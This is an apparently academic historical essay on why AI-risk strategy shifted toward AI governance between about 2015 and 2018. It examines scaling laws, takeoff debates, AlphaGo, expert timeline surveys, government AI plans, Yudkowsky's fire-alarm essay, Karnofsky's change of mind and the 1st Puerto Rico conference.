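The memo is hard to date. Amodei told Patel that he had held the hypothesis since 2017 and wrote it down when GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model, "had just come out", which would be mid-2018. *What just happened?*, a critical retrospective by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, also puts the memo at around 2018. In an earlier interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023), Amodei traced the idea to his work on speech recognition at Baidu, where he had tried larger networks, longer training and more data, and had seen the same steady improvement each time. He said his view formed gradually between 2014 and 2017 as he saw the pattern again in video games and robotics. But he also told Patel in 2026 that when he first saw the scaling in 2019, he gave it perhaps a 50% chance of leading where he thought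 it might. These are his own recollections, and his company, Anthropic, has since grown rich on the idea. Even by his account, Amodei, one of the idea's earliest believers, was quite unsure of it in 2019, two years after FHI's governance programme began.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) provided measurements to support the hunch that language models improve with scale. Jared Kaplan, who led the work, wrote in slides for a talk at CERN that progress is predictable from dataset size, the number of parameters in the network and the total compute used in training. The laws apply to the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Particular skills, such as arithmetic, can still appear abruptly. A company could now estimate part of the return on a large training run before paying for it, which favours whoever has the most money. Amodei told the Council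 on Foreign Relations that he and a group at OpenAI were among the first to recognise these laws, in 2019 and 2020.

The main difficulty with the first premise as a claim about AI is that ideas still mattered. OpenAI itself listed recent results that had needed only modest compute, and a team with a far better algorithm might not need a huge cluster. Sutskever argued in his emails that researchers need hardware to find out which ideas work. That argument is convincing for methods found by trial and error, as most of deep learning has been, but less convincing for an insight that someone could reach on paper.

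The premise has a different problem as a claim about what strategists believed. In May 2016 Karnofsky reviewed forecasts of when affordable computers would match the processing power of a brain, and concluded that they had very limited relevance to the future of AI. Amodei was one of the three technical advisers he relied on most. The forecasts were about the price of a given amount of computing, not the size of the largest training runs, so Karnofsky's conclusion did not directly contradict what OpenAI later found. Still, if the compute belief was already guiding strategy in 2016, his review is one place we would expect to find it.

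### Gradual progress and the order of events

Paul Christiano's essay "Takeoff Speeds", published on 24 February 2018, was the best-known argument for gradual progress in this period. Christiano, whose work on probabilistic metamathematics had been part of the early technical programme, had by then joined OpenAI. According to *What just happened?*, he built on Hanson's side of the old debate with Yudkowsky. He accepted that general AI would be hugely important but expected its ability to improve itself to grow continuously. The retrospective calls his writings the main arguments that changed the alignment community's view of the world.

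Gradual progress favours governance because laws take a long time to make. If AI passes through many dangerous but survivable stages, a government can learn from an accident at one stage and write rules for the next, but it will learn of the problem too late if one machine goes from harmless to unstoppable in a week. Dafoe (2018) made this dependence explicit in *AI Governance*, his research agenda for the new field. He began with the question of rapid general progress because much of his proposed work on different kinds of AI and the order of their arrival would be unproductive if many abilities arrived suddenly and together.

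But he did not treat gradualism as a recent discovery. He listed Yudkowsky, Bostrom and MIRI as expecting rapid progress and Hanson, Christiano and others as disagreeing, and said that doubt about a sudden local jump is implicit in most mainstream views. Hanson had argued for gradualism in 2008. A political scientist such as Dafoe, who came to AI from international relations, may never have expected a sudden jump. Some of the apparent change in belief could therefore reflect new people joining the field.

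| Belief | Private evidence | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies would lead | Altman's email, May 2015 | Karnofsky's list of laboratories, May 2016 |
| Compute was the main bottleneck | Sutskever's emails, June and July 2017; Amodei's memo, about 2018 | *AI and compute*, May 2018; scaling-law paper, 2020 |
| Progress would be gradual | | Hanson's blog posts, November 2008; Christiano's essay, February 2018 |

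By comparison, the centres date from about 2015, Brundage's career guide from June 2017, Open Philanthropy's grant to Yale from that July, and FHI's programme from the end of 2017. The compute belief therefore appears too late in the record to have started the turn. Even inside OpenAI, the evidence for it begins in the month of Brundage's guide, when the field already had its first projects and was recruiting people.

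The retrospective evidence suggests that the idea of scaling spread slowly, although documents often lag behind opinions and Amodei may have told friends about it years before he wrote his memo. *What just happened?* reports that in 2019 the alignment researcher Jan Leike presented a similar view to DeepMind's safety team, with general AI about six years away, and that almost nobody there was sympathetic except Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company. This is one person's impression of one laboratory, but the compute belief should have caught on early there.

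The belief could still have enlarged or influenced the turn toward governance later. GovAI (2018), the annual report of Dafoe's group at Oxford, described AI governance as a field in its infancy, so most of the field's growth was still to come when OpenAI published its trend.

### Whether a few developers are easier to govern

High costs do not necessarily keep developers few and visible. Training a system may be expensive, but running it can be much cheaper, and anyone who steals or copies the finished program avoids the cost of training. OpenAI pointed out that companies used most of their neural-network hardware to run existing systems. A firm with that many chips could move some of them to a large training run, and outsiders might see only an ordinary data centre. The number of developers can also grow, as OpenAI's founding showed.

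These points weaken the second premise but don't refute it, because the comparison is with a project in a basement. Sutskever estimated how many processors Google and Facebook had, and firms that hire well-known researchers and publish their results are easy to notice. A government with legal powers could presumably have learned more. But knowing that a company has a large cluster doesn't reveal what it is training, and useful regulation would probably require knowing both.

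The step from few developers to successful governance also has problems. A world of small teams might need governance more, because if ten clever people can cause a catastrophe, someone has to stop every such group, perhaps by monitoring how everybody uses computers. Dafoe noted in his agenda that very extensive surveillance, despite its dangers, might help to prevent world-destroying technology. But governance is less likely to succeed in this world, and the poor chance of success had put Yudkowsky off political strategies. The large-laboratory picture therefore improves the tractability of governance, meaning how far extra effort can be expected to make progress, rather than increasing the need for it.

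Development by large laboratories may not improve the prospects for governance much. These laboratories compete for customers, staff and prestige, and the states that could regulate them compete with one another. Dafoe feared that governments would come to see AI as a strategic industry, protect their national champions and perhaps take over research themselves. A government in that position would be regulating the same developers it wanted to stay ahead of foreign rivals.

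The race model of 2013 gives some support to both views. In the model, disaster is less likely with two hostile teams than with five, so having fewer developers helps even without a regulator. But the risk rises if the two teams know each other's capabilities. Showing a team's capabilities to an inspector might therefore be useful, but an international agreement could easily reveal them to the team's rival as well, which might be harmful.

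Dafoe also listed six conditions that make international cooperation on AI more likely. The parties must see great gains from an agreement, and it helps if they already trust one another. They need a shared idea of what compliance means and a quick way to verify it. Being cheated must not be too dangerous, and the temptation to cheat must be low. He judged AI less suitable for cooperation than other fields on the last four conditions. He was more hopeful about the gains, because countries might come to see unrestricted racing as a threat to their existence, and about trust, because relations between China and the West were then fairly cooperative compared with those in earlier arms races.

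Nuclear weapons are a useful comparison because their builders were always few and fairly visible. Dafoe cited the failure of America's Baruch Plan in the 1946 negotiations and the success of the efforts that led to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Both cases involved few parties, so the number of developers cannot by itself have decided the outcome. The third premise is plausible if it means only that bargaining with five laboratories is easier than finding five thousand hidden teams, but it does not follow that the bargaining will work.

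### The reasons in the early governance texts

If the four-premise argument had produced the turn, the people who built the field should have used it when they explained their work. Dafoe's agenda, which he drafted in July 2017 and published in August 2018, is the best place to check. He wrote it for people and funders who cared about extreme risks, so he had no reason to hide the argument.

He listed four possible sources of catastrophe. Lie detection, autonomous weapons and constant surveillance might let a ruler establish a totalitarian state that nobody could remove. New weapons or sudden shifts in power might lead a state to start a preventive war, or make a crisis move too fast for human control. Developers might build superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values, especially if they were racing. Competition might also make people gradually give up what they care about, because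 anyone who put other goals ahead of competing would lose wealth and power to those who didn't. All four could happen whether AI was expensive or cheap.

Compute has a modest place in the agenda. Dafoe listed it among the probable inputs to AI progress, with talent, data, insight and money. He reported OpenAI's new doubling time in a single sentence, as one of several trends that researchers might model, and elsewhere asked how a state or company might close off research or assets such as compute. He expected a few firms to dominate, but mainly because better AI attracts customers, whose data then improve the AI, and because a service that is expensive to develop can be cheap to supply to one more person. He presented oligopoly as a risk of AI rather than as a convenience for regulators.

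The belief about large companies is easier to find. To show why the work was urgent, Dafoe asked his readers to imagine a leading AI laboratory that expects, within 6 to 24 months of a big push, to achieve superhuman abilities in areas like persuasion, cyber-operations and strategy. He then asked what advice researchers should have ready for the laboratory and for governments, which suggests he was picturing a developer that would look for advice rather than a secret basement project.

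Dafoe's other statements from this period had the same emphasis. In a 2017 Boston talk published by CEA, he argued that superhuman AI in strategically important areas would transform international politics and might destabilise it profoundly. In the abstract for a later Stanford lecture, *Governing the AI Revolution*, he asked who the relevant actors are and how they can avoid an international arms race. He again spoke of the danger that AI would destabilise global politics when he described his group of almost a dozen researchers to Wiblin in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*.

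The trend in compute could have influenced Dafoe privately. He thanked Amodei among the people who had helped most with the agenda, so he may well have heard about scaling before the public did. But he plainly knew of the trend by August 2018 and still gave it little weight, which makes a hidden influence less likely. Judging by his texts, the fourth premise is mostly false of compute and partly true of large companies. His main stated reasons were races, war and state power, which Shulman and Armstrong had written about in 2011, before any of these beliefs about laboratories became common.

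### The debate over shifting arguments

Some researchers noticed during these years that the case for worrying about AI was changing. Garfinkel (2018) distinguished three concerns in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to effective altruists in London. AI might destabilise relations between great powers, lock in bad decisions for a very long time, or cause accidents so severe that civilisation never recovered. Most of the published argument for the third concern came from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays, and most of it predated the rise of deep learning.

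Garfinkel thought the older scenarios fitted machine learning badly. In them, a single system makes a massive jump in ability, then somebody gives it a simple goal, which it pursues in a way nobody intended. In machine learning, roughly speaking, people choose a goal or a form of feedback first, and the system becomes more capable over time. Engineers had also trained systems to do things that nobody can specify exactly, such as recognise faces or fly a helicopter, so it was unclear why human preferences should be uniquely hard to learn. He added that he was not a technical researcher and that none of these doubts was decisive. Many people in AI safety had told him that their reasons for concern were different, and often unpublished.

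He was not much more confident about the newer arguments. Few people had studied whether AI would be destabilising, and even a serious war might not affect the distant future. He warned of "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons keep changing. Such drift could be a sign that people had settled on the conclusion before finding reasons for it.

*What just happened?* judges the technical side of the field more harshly. It says that people wanted to do something that felt important and favoured whichever arguments justified it, and that researchers at the leading companies ended up defending work that sped up AI by calling it a contribution to safety. It nevertheless considers Christiano's forecast of slower progress to have been more accurate than Yudkowsky's original one, so the change of argument was an improvement on that question.

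Deep learning was a large change in the evidence, so new reasons for concern about AI are not suspicious in themselves. Dafoe kept the older argument about misaligned superintelligence as one of his four sources of catastrophe and credited the early work with important insights. He also described structural risks as relatively neglected, and in that respect his agenda added to the old case. The change would look more like drift if the reasons had changed while the work stayed the same, but people who worried about war and racing to build AI started hiring political scientists.

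That only partly answers Garfinkel, who was asking whether AI work of any kind deserved so much of the movement's attention. He was fairly optimistic about both safety and governance as areas to work in, partly because he thought probably fewer than a hundred people in the world were doing either with the very long term in mind.

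## Public deep-learning milestones

Another explanation for the turn toward governance starts from the successes of deep learning, which were public, while OpenAI's emails about computing clusters stayed private for years. Between 2012 and 2016, a few striking results made advanced AI seem nearer and drew attention from the press and governments, so governance came to look both urgent and possible.

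The milestones could have turned AI-risk strategy toward governance in two ways. In the timelines route, they shortened strategists' timelines (their estimates of when AI will reach a given level), and people who thought they had less time turned to governance. In the government route, the milestones made officials willing to discuss AI, regardless of anyone's timelines. Either route could work without the other. A minister may worry about jobs without expecting general AI, and a strategist may expect general AI soon but still think it hopeless to work with governments.

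### What the milestones showed

In the ImageNet contest, programs had to label photographs from a thousand categories. In autumn 2012, AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label for about 15% of the test images, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. AlexNet learned its visual features from labelled examples, while its strongest rivals relied on features engineers had designed. The result changed the research field well before most of the public had heard of it.

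In December 2013, DeepMind described a program that learned to play seven Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score, without being given the rules. A version published in *Nature* in February 2015 used the same method on 49 games. It beat professional game testers at 47% of them but needed hundreds of hours of play, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

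DeepMind revealed AlphaGo in late January 2016, reporting in *Nature* that it had beaten the European Go champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. It used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, and combined them with a search through possible continuations. In March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. By then it had probably played about a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. Go suits this kind of training unusually well because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and always determine who has won, which is not true of most human work.

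### Expert forecasts before and after AlphaGo

The best systematic evidence about timelines comes from two surveys of AI experts, one conducted in the months after AlexNet's victory and the other in the weeks after AlphaGo's. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported the earlier survey. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the later one with Dafoe and two others, and published the main results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Both surveys asked about "high-level machine intelligence" but defined it differently.

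| | Müller and Bostrom | Grace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When | November 2012 to May 2013 | 3 May to 28 June 2016 |
| Answers | 170 of 549 people (31%) | 352 of 1,634 people (21%) |
| Who | Attendees of conferences on the philosophy of AI and on general AI; members of the Greek AI association; 100 highly cited AI authors | Authors of papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015 |
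| What machines must do | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Median year for a 50% chance | 2040 | 2057 |

The 2016 survey's date for general AI was 17 years later than the 2012 survey's. It should have been earlier if AlphaGo had made experts expect general AI sooner. AI Impacts called the later date surprising given the progress between the surveys, but less so because the definition had changed. A machine that could replace most office workers and drivers might meet the 2012 definition but fall far short of the 2016 one.

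The samples differ too. Attendees of general-AI conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted gave 72 of the 170 answers in the earlier survey, and many of them thought the field should aim directly at general AI. Their median was 2040, compared with 2050 for the 29 highly cited authors who replied. If we compare only those 29 with the machine-learning researchers of 2016, the gap shrinks to seven years, which the stricter definition could easily account for.

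Answers also depended heavily on how the question was worded. The 2057 figure comes from people who were asked to name a year for a given probability, as in the earlier survey, and their median answer was 40 years away. Others were asked for the probability that such machines would exist within 40 years, and their median answer was 30%, lower than the 50% implied by the first group's answers. Grace and colleagues combined both kinds of answer into one forecast, an even chance within 45 years. They asked a third group when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the combined forecast was 122 years. Occupations are made of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation, and the forecast for occupations should be no later than the one for tasks. Because two such similar questions produced forecasts 77 years apart, the surveys could not have detected a shift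 of a few years after AlphaGo.

Surveys offer some hints about how researchers saw the milestones. The earlier survey asked which research approaches were most likely to contribute to high-level machine intelligence. About 40% of respondents picked neural networks, which ranked fourth, behind cognitive science and two other approaches that drew on the study of minds and brains. So AlexNet had not yet convinced this group that deep learning was the most promising approach. By 2016, 67% of respondents to the later survey thought their field had moved faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, and only 10% thought the opposite. Researchers could evidently notice that progress was speeding up and still expect general AI to be decades away.

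Later surveys that kept the 2016 definition are easier to compare. The combined forecast was 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in a 2022 survey, so six more years of milestones had made almost no difference. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the forecast was 2047 in the next survey, which took place in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Public successes can therefore move expert opinion a long way, but there is no sign that AlphaGo did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts from spring 2026 for AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that such AI arrives this century, the median was 2050 among experts and 2047 among forecasters with strong records.

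None of this settles what strategists thought. They were a small group and could have changed their minds while most researchers did not, and some did. When Yudkowsky discussed AlphaGo on LessWrong in 2017, one reader replied that Go had been on his list of things AI would master shortly before the end, and that seeing it happen had made him far more worried. He added that many people he had talked to were even more worried.

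The timelines route still does poorly on the direction test, because expecting AI sooner gives people more reason to do every kind of AI-risk work. Shorter timelines may even count against governance. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that political strategies usually take decades, which is a good reason to avoid them if little time remains. Brundage argued instead in 2017 that slow policies need an early start. Both inferences are reasonable, so a change in timelines cannot by itself explain why people chose governance.

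### Government reports and plans

The government route better explains why the turn was toward governance, because an official who wants to hear about AI is more useful to a policy researcher than to a mathematician. In May 2016, the White House's National Science and Technology Council chartered a subcommittee on machine learning and AI, and the White House science office co-hosted five public workshops that year, according to the council's October report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (NSTC, 2016). A plan for federally funded research was released with the report, and the White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) followed in December.

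By the time of the October report, officials had begun to discuss AI policy without accepting that there was much danger of catastrophe. The report concluded that practitioners must ensure that AI systems are "governable" and stay consistent with human values, a passage that the privacy group EPIC quoted in *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) and that would have pleased people who worried about AI risk. But Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) pointed out that the administration was not pushing for broad regulation of AI. The administration also thought that general AI was decades away, according to Conditt's *US Government getting serious about artificial intelligence in newly released report* (2016).

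AlphaGo's influence is harder to judge. The subcommittee was formed about two months after the match with Lee, which is quick for a government, so planning had probably already begun. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues, 2022) examines why so many countries produced AI policies from 2016 onwards. It mentions AlphaGo's victory as an example of how the idea of machines surpassing human intelligence caught the public imagination, but gives more weight to the range of AI's effects, including those on jobs, elections and welfare, and to international bodies such as the World Economic Forum, which put AI on political leaders' agenda. It also cites the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook data, but that broke in 2018, too late to explain the first reports.

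Ulnicane and colleagues drew on research about technological hype, which treats expectations as a cause of present behaviour whether or not they are accurate. If enough people expect a technology to matter, funders and officials start to prepare for it, and their preparations make it matter more. This makes the government route more plausible, because AlphaGo could have prompted governments to act even if experts learned nothing from it about when general AI would arrive. Influence may also have run the other way, from people warning about AI to governments. Critics complained that early policy documents, including those from the White House and the British House of Commons, sometimes relied on public figures such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking instead of AI experts. Both men had warned about AI in 2014, before AlphaGo was made public.

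The following summer, China's State Council (2017) issued a national plan, *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, telling ministries and provincial governments to seize a strategic opportunity and build a "first-mover advantage". The council aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan is dated 8 July and was issued on 20 July, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

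AlphaGo's victory over the Chinese champion Ke Jie in Wuzhen probably did not prompt the plan. The match took place only two months earlier, and a plan with targets for the next thirteen years probably took longer than that to draft. Some of the groundwork was also older than AlphaGo's fame. The *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, which China adopted in May 2016, carried out a State Council policy from 2015. DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017) describes how Chinese businesses were also investing heavily in self-driving cars, chatbots and financial software. The match against Lee may have made AI a higher priority in Beijing, but the government was already interested in it.

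The Chinese plan came too late to have started the turn toward governance. Brundage had published his career guide the month before, and Dafoe's group at Yale had been working since at least the start of the year. The plan could still have enlarged the field, and news of it reached OpenAI's leaders within a day of its release. It also gave researchers a real example of the international race that Shulman and Armstrong could only imagine in 2011.

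Government interest in AI was partly a new danger because it could lead to a race between countries. By August 2018 Jessica Cussins, the Future of Life Institute's policy specialist, had mapped AI strategies in 27 countries, most of which had no concrete policies yet. On the institute's podcast *Artificial Intelligence*, she listed leaders who had promised that their countries would be first, and Dafoe called the danger of such a race the most important issue to work on over the coming decades. If the milestones encouraged governments to compete, they increased the need for governance but did not necessarily make it easier.

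### Dafoe's case to machine-learning researchers

In 2017 Dafoe presented the new field to an audience of machine-learning researchers, and his slides show which developments he thought would persuade them. He first addressed a common misunderstanding. Paying attention to a technology's risks, he said, implies only that attention might reduce them, not that the technology does more harm than good or that disaster is likely. He then went from familiar problems, such as biased algorithms in hiring and policing, to more extreme ones, such as mass unemployment.

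Next he quoted DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, who had warned that January about a race in which developers cut corners on safety. Hassabis expected the problem to be hard once national governments were involved. Soon afterwards he showed slides headed "Massive Media Reaction" and "National Strategies". The second included a draft American report from February 2017 on how Chinese investors were gaining access to American technology. Coming after the Hassabis quotation, the slides make the press coverage and government activity look like evidence that a race was already forming.

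Dafoe warned his audience against being too sure that general AI would come or too sure that it would not, and he did not say it was close. He also said it was a mistake to give up studying a possibility because it is uncertain. He then listed areas where narrow AI was most likely to have transformative effects, such as finance and surveillance, before showing the 2016 survey's forecasts. Later he asked the researchers to help with forecasting, improve public understanding and build an international network for science diplomacy.

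The slides' text does not mention AlphaGo or any other past success of deep learning. This is only weak evidence against the milestones as a cause, because this audience hardly needed to be told about them, and AlphaGo was presumably one reason for the media reaction. Slides also show how a speaker tries to persuade others, and the reasons that persuaded him may have been different. Still, the slides fit the government route better than the timelines route. Dafoe's own involvement points the same way, though less clearly. He was already helping to run a survey of AI experts in the spring of 2016, so his interest in the subject dates from at least the weeks after the match, and probably earlier.

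### The order of events, and MIRI's response

AlphaGo came too late to have started the turn toward governance. The Future of Life Institute held its Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, a year before the AlphaGo paper, and Open Philanthropy had chosen AI as a focus area before AlphaGo's match, though it announced AI risk as a major priority only in May 2016. AlexNet and the first Atari program came early enough. They probably contributed indirectly, by convincing companies such as Google that AI was worth buying. But the first programmes devoted to governance opened about five years after AlexNet, so if either milestone caused them, it must have done so slowly or through several intermediate steps.

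AlphaGo is a more plausible explanation for the field's growth after 2016. The main difficulty with this explanation is that MIRI kept to technical research while FHI opened a governance programme. MIRI's leaders took AlphaGo seriously and concluded that more people should work on alignment. In October 2017 Yudkowsky published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay arguing against waiting for clearer signs before starting work. He cited three research agendas, all technical, as proof that there was already useful work to do. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced the essay alongside new write-ups on decision theory.

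### Yudkowsky's "fire alarm" argument

The essay begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argues that people are afraid of looking foolish, so each stays calm while checking whether anyone else is alarmed. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels embarrassed about leaving.

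Yudkowsky argued that no event will do this for general AI. Experts are often badly wrong about timing even when they are close to success. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Three years before he oversaw the first nuclear chain reaction in uranium, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that such a reaction was impossible. Anyone further from the leading project knows even less. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. Most of them had agreed that general AI was far off, but only two answered, after a silence.

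Any impressive result might also mean only that the task required less intelligence than people thought. Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires, so the first tasks computers master tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, observers learned mostly that a computer could play chess without much general ability. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo was different because its methods looked fairly general, and it lowered his estimate of how hard it would be to match the human brain's learning. But he accepted that nobody could disprove the claim that Go had simply turned out to be easier than expected.

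The argument has weak points. The Wright and Fermi examples were chosen because the forecasts failed, and Yudkowsky admitted that people had also said "decades away" when it was true. He took the 77-year discrepancy in the 2016 survey as a sign that respondents were giving answers that sounded respectable. One reader suggested instead that the people with the later date had first estimated when machines would replace truck drivers, surgeons and others, and may have pushed each answer later to stay consistent. Another reader observed that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to, so a community could perhaps agree in advance on which result would count as an alarm. This might help a small group that trusted its own agreement, but a larger public would probably still argue afterwards about whether the chosen task had been a good test.

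Yudkowsky was mostly right about AlphaGo. Within a few months of the match, machine-learning researchers gave general AI an even chance of arriving within about 40 years, and the White House also thought it was decades away. But governance did not need the kind of alarm he had in mind, because a university can hire a political scientist to study AI, and a government can hold a workshop on it, without anyone having to say publicly that general AI is near. AlphaGo probably made it easier to take AI seriously as a policy subject, even though predicting general AI within ten years could still make someone look foolish.

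## The search for mainstream credibility

The search for mainstream credibility, another explanation of the turn toward governance, also centers on the fear of looking foolish. In 2012 hardly any well-known computer scientists would publicly back the case for AI risk. By January 2015 dozens had signed an open letter on how to make AI beneficial.

This explanation involves two mechanisms, framing and endorsement. Framing means that AI-risk groups chose topics and language that respected audiences would accept. Endorsement means that people who had held back saw respected figures take the problem seriously, treated this as evidence, and changed their minds. Framing can change what kind of work people do, while endorsement mainly changes how many people work on the problem, unless the endorsers prefer one kind of work to another.

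### Karnofsky's change of mind

The best record of endorsement having an effect is Holden Karnofsky's explanation of why he came to support work on AI risk. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), dated 6 September, summarises it, and Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives the full version. As head of Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky had influence over far more money than most people.

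Karnofsky first met the argument in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. He accepted that very powerful AI was possible and that its goals might not match human values, but he felt unqualified to judge MIRI's ideas. He looked for endorsements from relevant experts and found almost none. He assumed that any important topic has its experts, and that if the experts on AI ignored MIRI, they probably had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to state.

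By 2012 Karnofsky thought he knew the main counterargument. MIRI pictured advanced AI as an agent, which acts by itself to achieve a goal. He thought AI could just as well be a tool, which works out an answer and leaves the decision to its user. Friends in technical jobs often found this idea natural, and none of the MIRI supporters he asked could give him a good reason to expect agents. That year he published a long criticism of MIRI that relied on both the tool argument and the lack of endorsements.

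Karnofsky also distrusted MIRI's plans. Its staff seemed to think they might build general AI themselves, well ahead of everyone else, which he had long found unrealistic. He had rejected at least MIRI's version of the small-team scenario years before he took up AI risk, so that rejection cannot explain why he changed his mind.

Karnofsky's view began to change in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on machine learning. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were uninterested in MIRI's topics or afraid of seeming unserious if they discussed them, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss the danger. Open Philanthropy's staff began a short investigation in January 2014. In June, Karnofsky wrote that his best guess was that people were failing to act even though there was a reasonable chance that acting would help. He was already leaning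 toward the cause when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer.

Karnofsky still called the book's publication and reception his "most dramatic update". He had skimmed the book in advance and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", the problem of giving machines goals that match human values. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use his tool argument. Friends told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, so those colleagues could hardly have had good answers to them.

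Before the book came out, experts' silence could have meant either that they had an answer or that they had never thought about the question. The book was a useful test because its fame gave them a reason to reply. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of seeing no convincing reply was 20% if experts had an answer all along and 80% if they did not. Someone who began 80% confident that experts had an answer would fall to 50% after seeing no convincing reply.

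This reasoning has a weakness. Karnofsky had looked for endorsements because he felt unqualified to judge MIRI's arguments, but now he had to judge the replies to Bostrom's. Some experts may also have had good objections but thought a philosopher's book not worth answering. The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015 was a better test in this respect, because it brought AI researchers face to face with the people worried about AI risk. Open Philanthropy paused its investigation to wait for the conference, and Karnofsky called the reports from it another major update.

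The open letter that followed was worded so broadly that he did not take it as a clear endorsement of *Superintelligence*. He concluded that his guess about hidden counterarguments had been wrong and that no mainstream field had the relevant expertise. The risks combined technical and social questions that did not belong to any particular branch of computer science.

Deep learning played a smaller part in his change of mind, mostly by weakening the tool argument. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and Karnofsky came to think that this might make agents easier to build than tools. He had also expected people to be able to see how an AI reaches its answers, which is very hard with a trained network. He also mentioned other influences, such as a better opinion of effective altruists and of MIRI's management. He did not significantly change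 his mind about how soon transformative AI might arrive until 2015, when he already believed the danger was real.

In the AI part of his account, he does not mention the cost of compute or the size of the leading laboratories. If the large-laboratory picture had brought him to AI risk, he would probably have included it in such a long and candid list. The omission is weaker evidence about governance, since he was explaining why he took the danger seriously, not how he would divide his grants.

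Karnofsky was looking back over several years, but parts of his account can be checked. He quoted his own words from June 2014, and GiveWell's overview had already described how the investigation began with the question of why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little, and how it stopped for the conference. The account is also unflattering to him, since he admits to misreading the experts for years. It passes the timing test easily but does less well on the direction test, because the endorsements that moved him were mostly about value alignment, which is a technical problem. In the case for funding that he published through Open Philanthropy in May 2016, the first useful work he named was also technical.

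### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute held "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to *The future of artificial intelligence*, from the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, Jaan Tallinn paid for it. The institute counted about 80 participants. They included the three founders of DeepMind, Google's general counsel, economists, legal scholars, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Musk and Sutskever.

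The organisers tried to make AI researchers comfortable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific committee of eleven people: nine AI researchers or founders of DeepMind, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, and the physicist Max Tegmark, the institute's president. Nobody on the committee came from MIRI or FHI, so AI researchers were hosts of the meeting and not just its audience. The organisers admitted no journalists, forbade participants to repeat anyone's remarks without permission, and did not announce the conference until it was over, as a LessWrong post, *Slides online from The Future of AI*, pointed out. These precautions make sense if researchers were afraid of appearing unserious. Tegmark also used the warm location to attract people. In a podcast episode, *The Scouts*, he recalled sending an invitation that showed a man digging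 his car out of the snow next to a picture of the hotel beach.

Four three-hour sessions followed a morning of overview talks. The first was on jobs and economic growth. The second covered how and when somebody might create human-level AI, and its organisers put off discussion of machines' goals until the afternoon. The third was "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with talks by Bostrom and Musk and with Yudkowsky on the panel. A researcher who thought superintelligence was nonsense could therefore attend for the other three sessions, and would probably also hear the case for taking it seriously.

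The last morning covered law and ethics. The programme's question was how legislation could best protect "the AI industry and consumers", and its example was self-driving cars that halve the 32,000 annual deaths on American roads but bring their makers 16,000 lawsuits. The programme also mentioned criminal uses of AI and military systems, but not an international race to build advanced AI or treaties to prevent one, although Shulman and Armstrong had written about both in 2011. A quarter of the main sessions were on law and ethics, but little of that time seems to have gone to the governance of catastrophic risk.

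In MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*, Nate Soares, who was about to become its director, explained that the institute had compiled its mathematical technical agenda to prepare for the Puerto Rico conference. He wrote six papers for the agenda, and the institute was pleased with the results. Soon afterwards, Soares said that a year earlier, long-term questions about smarter-than-human AI had not been part of mainstream discussion. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) describes a "tipping point" and continuing conversations with the AI companies DeepMind and Vicarious.

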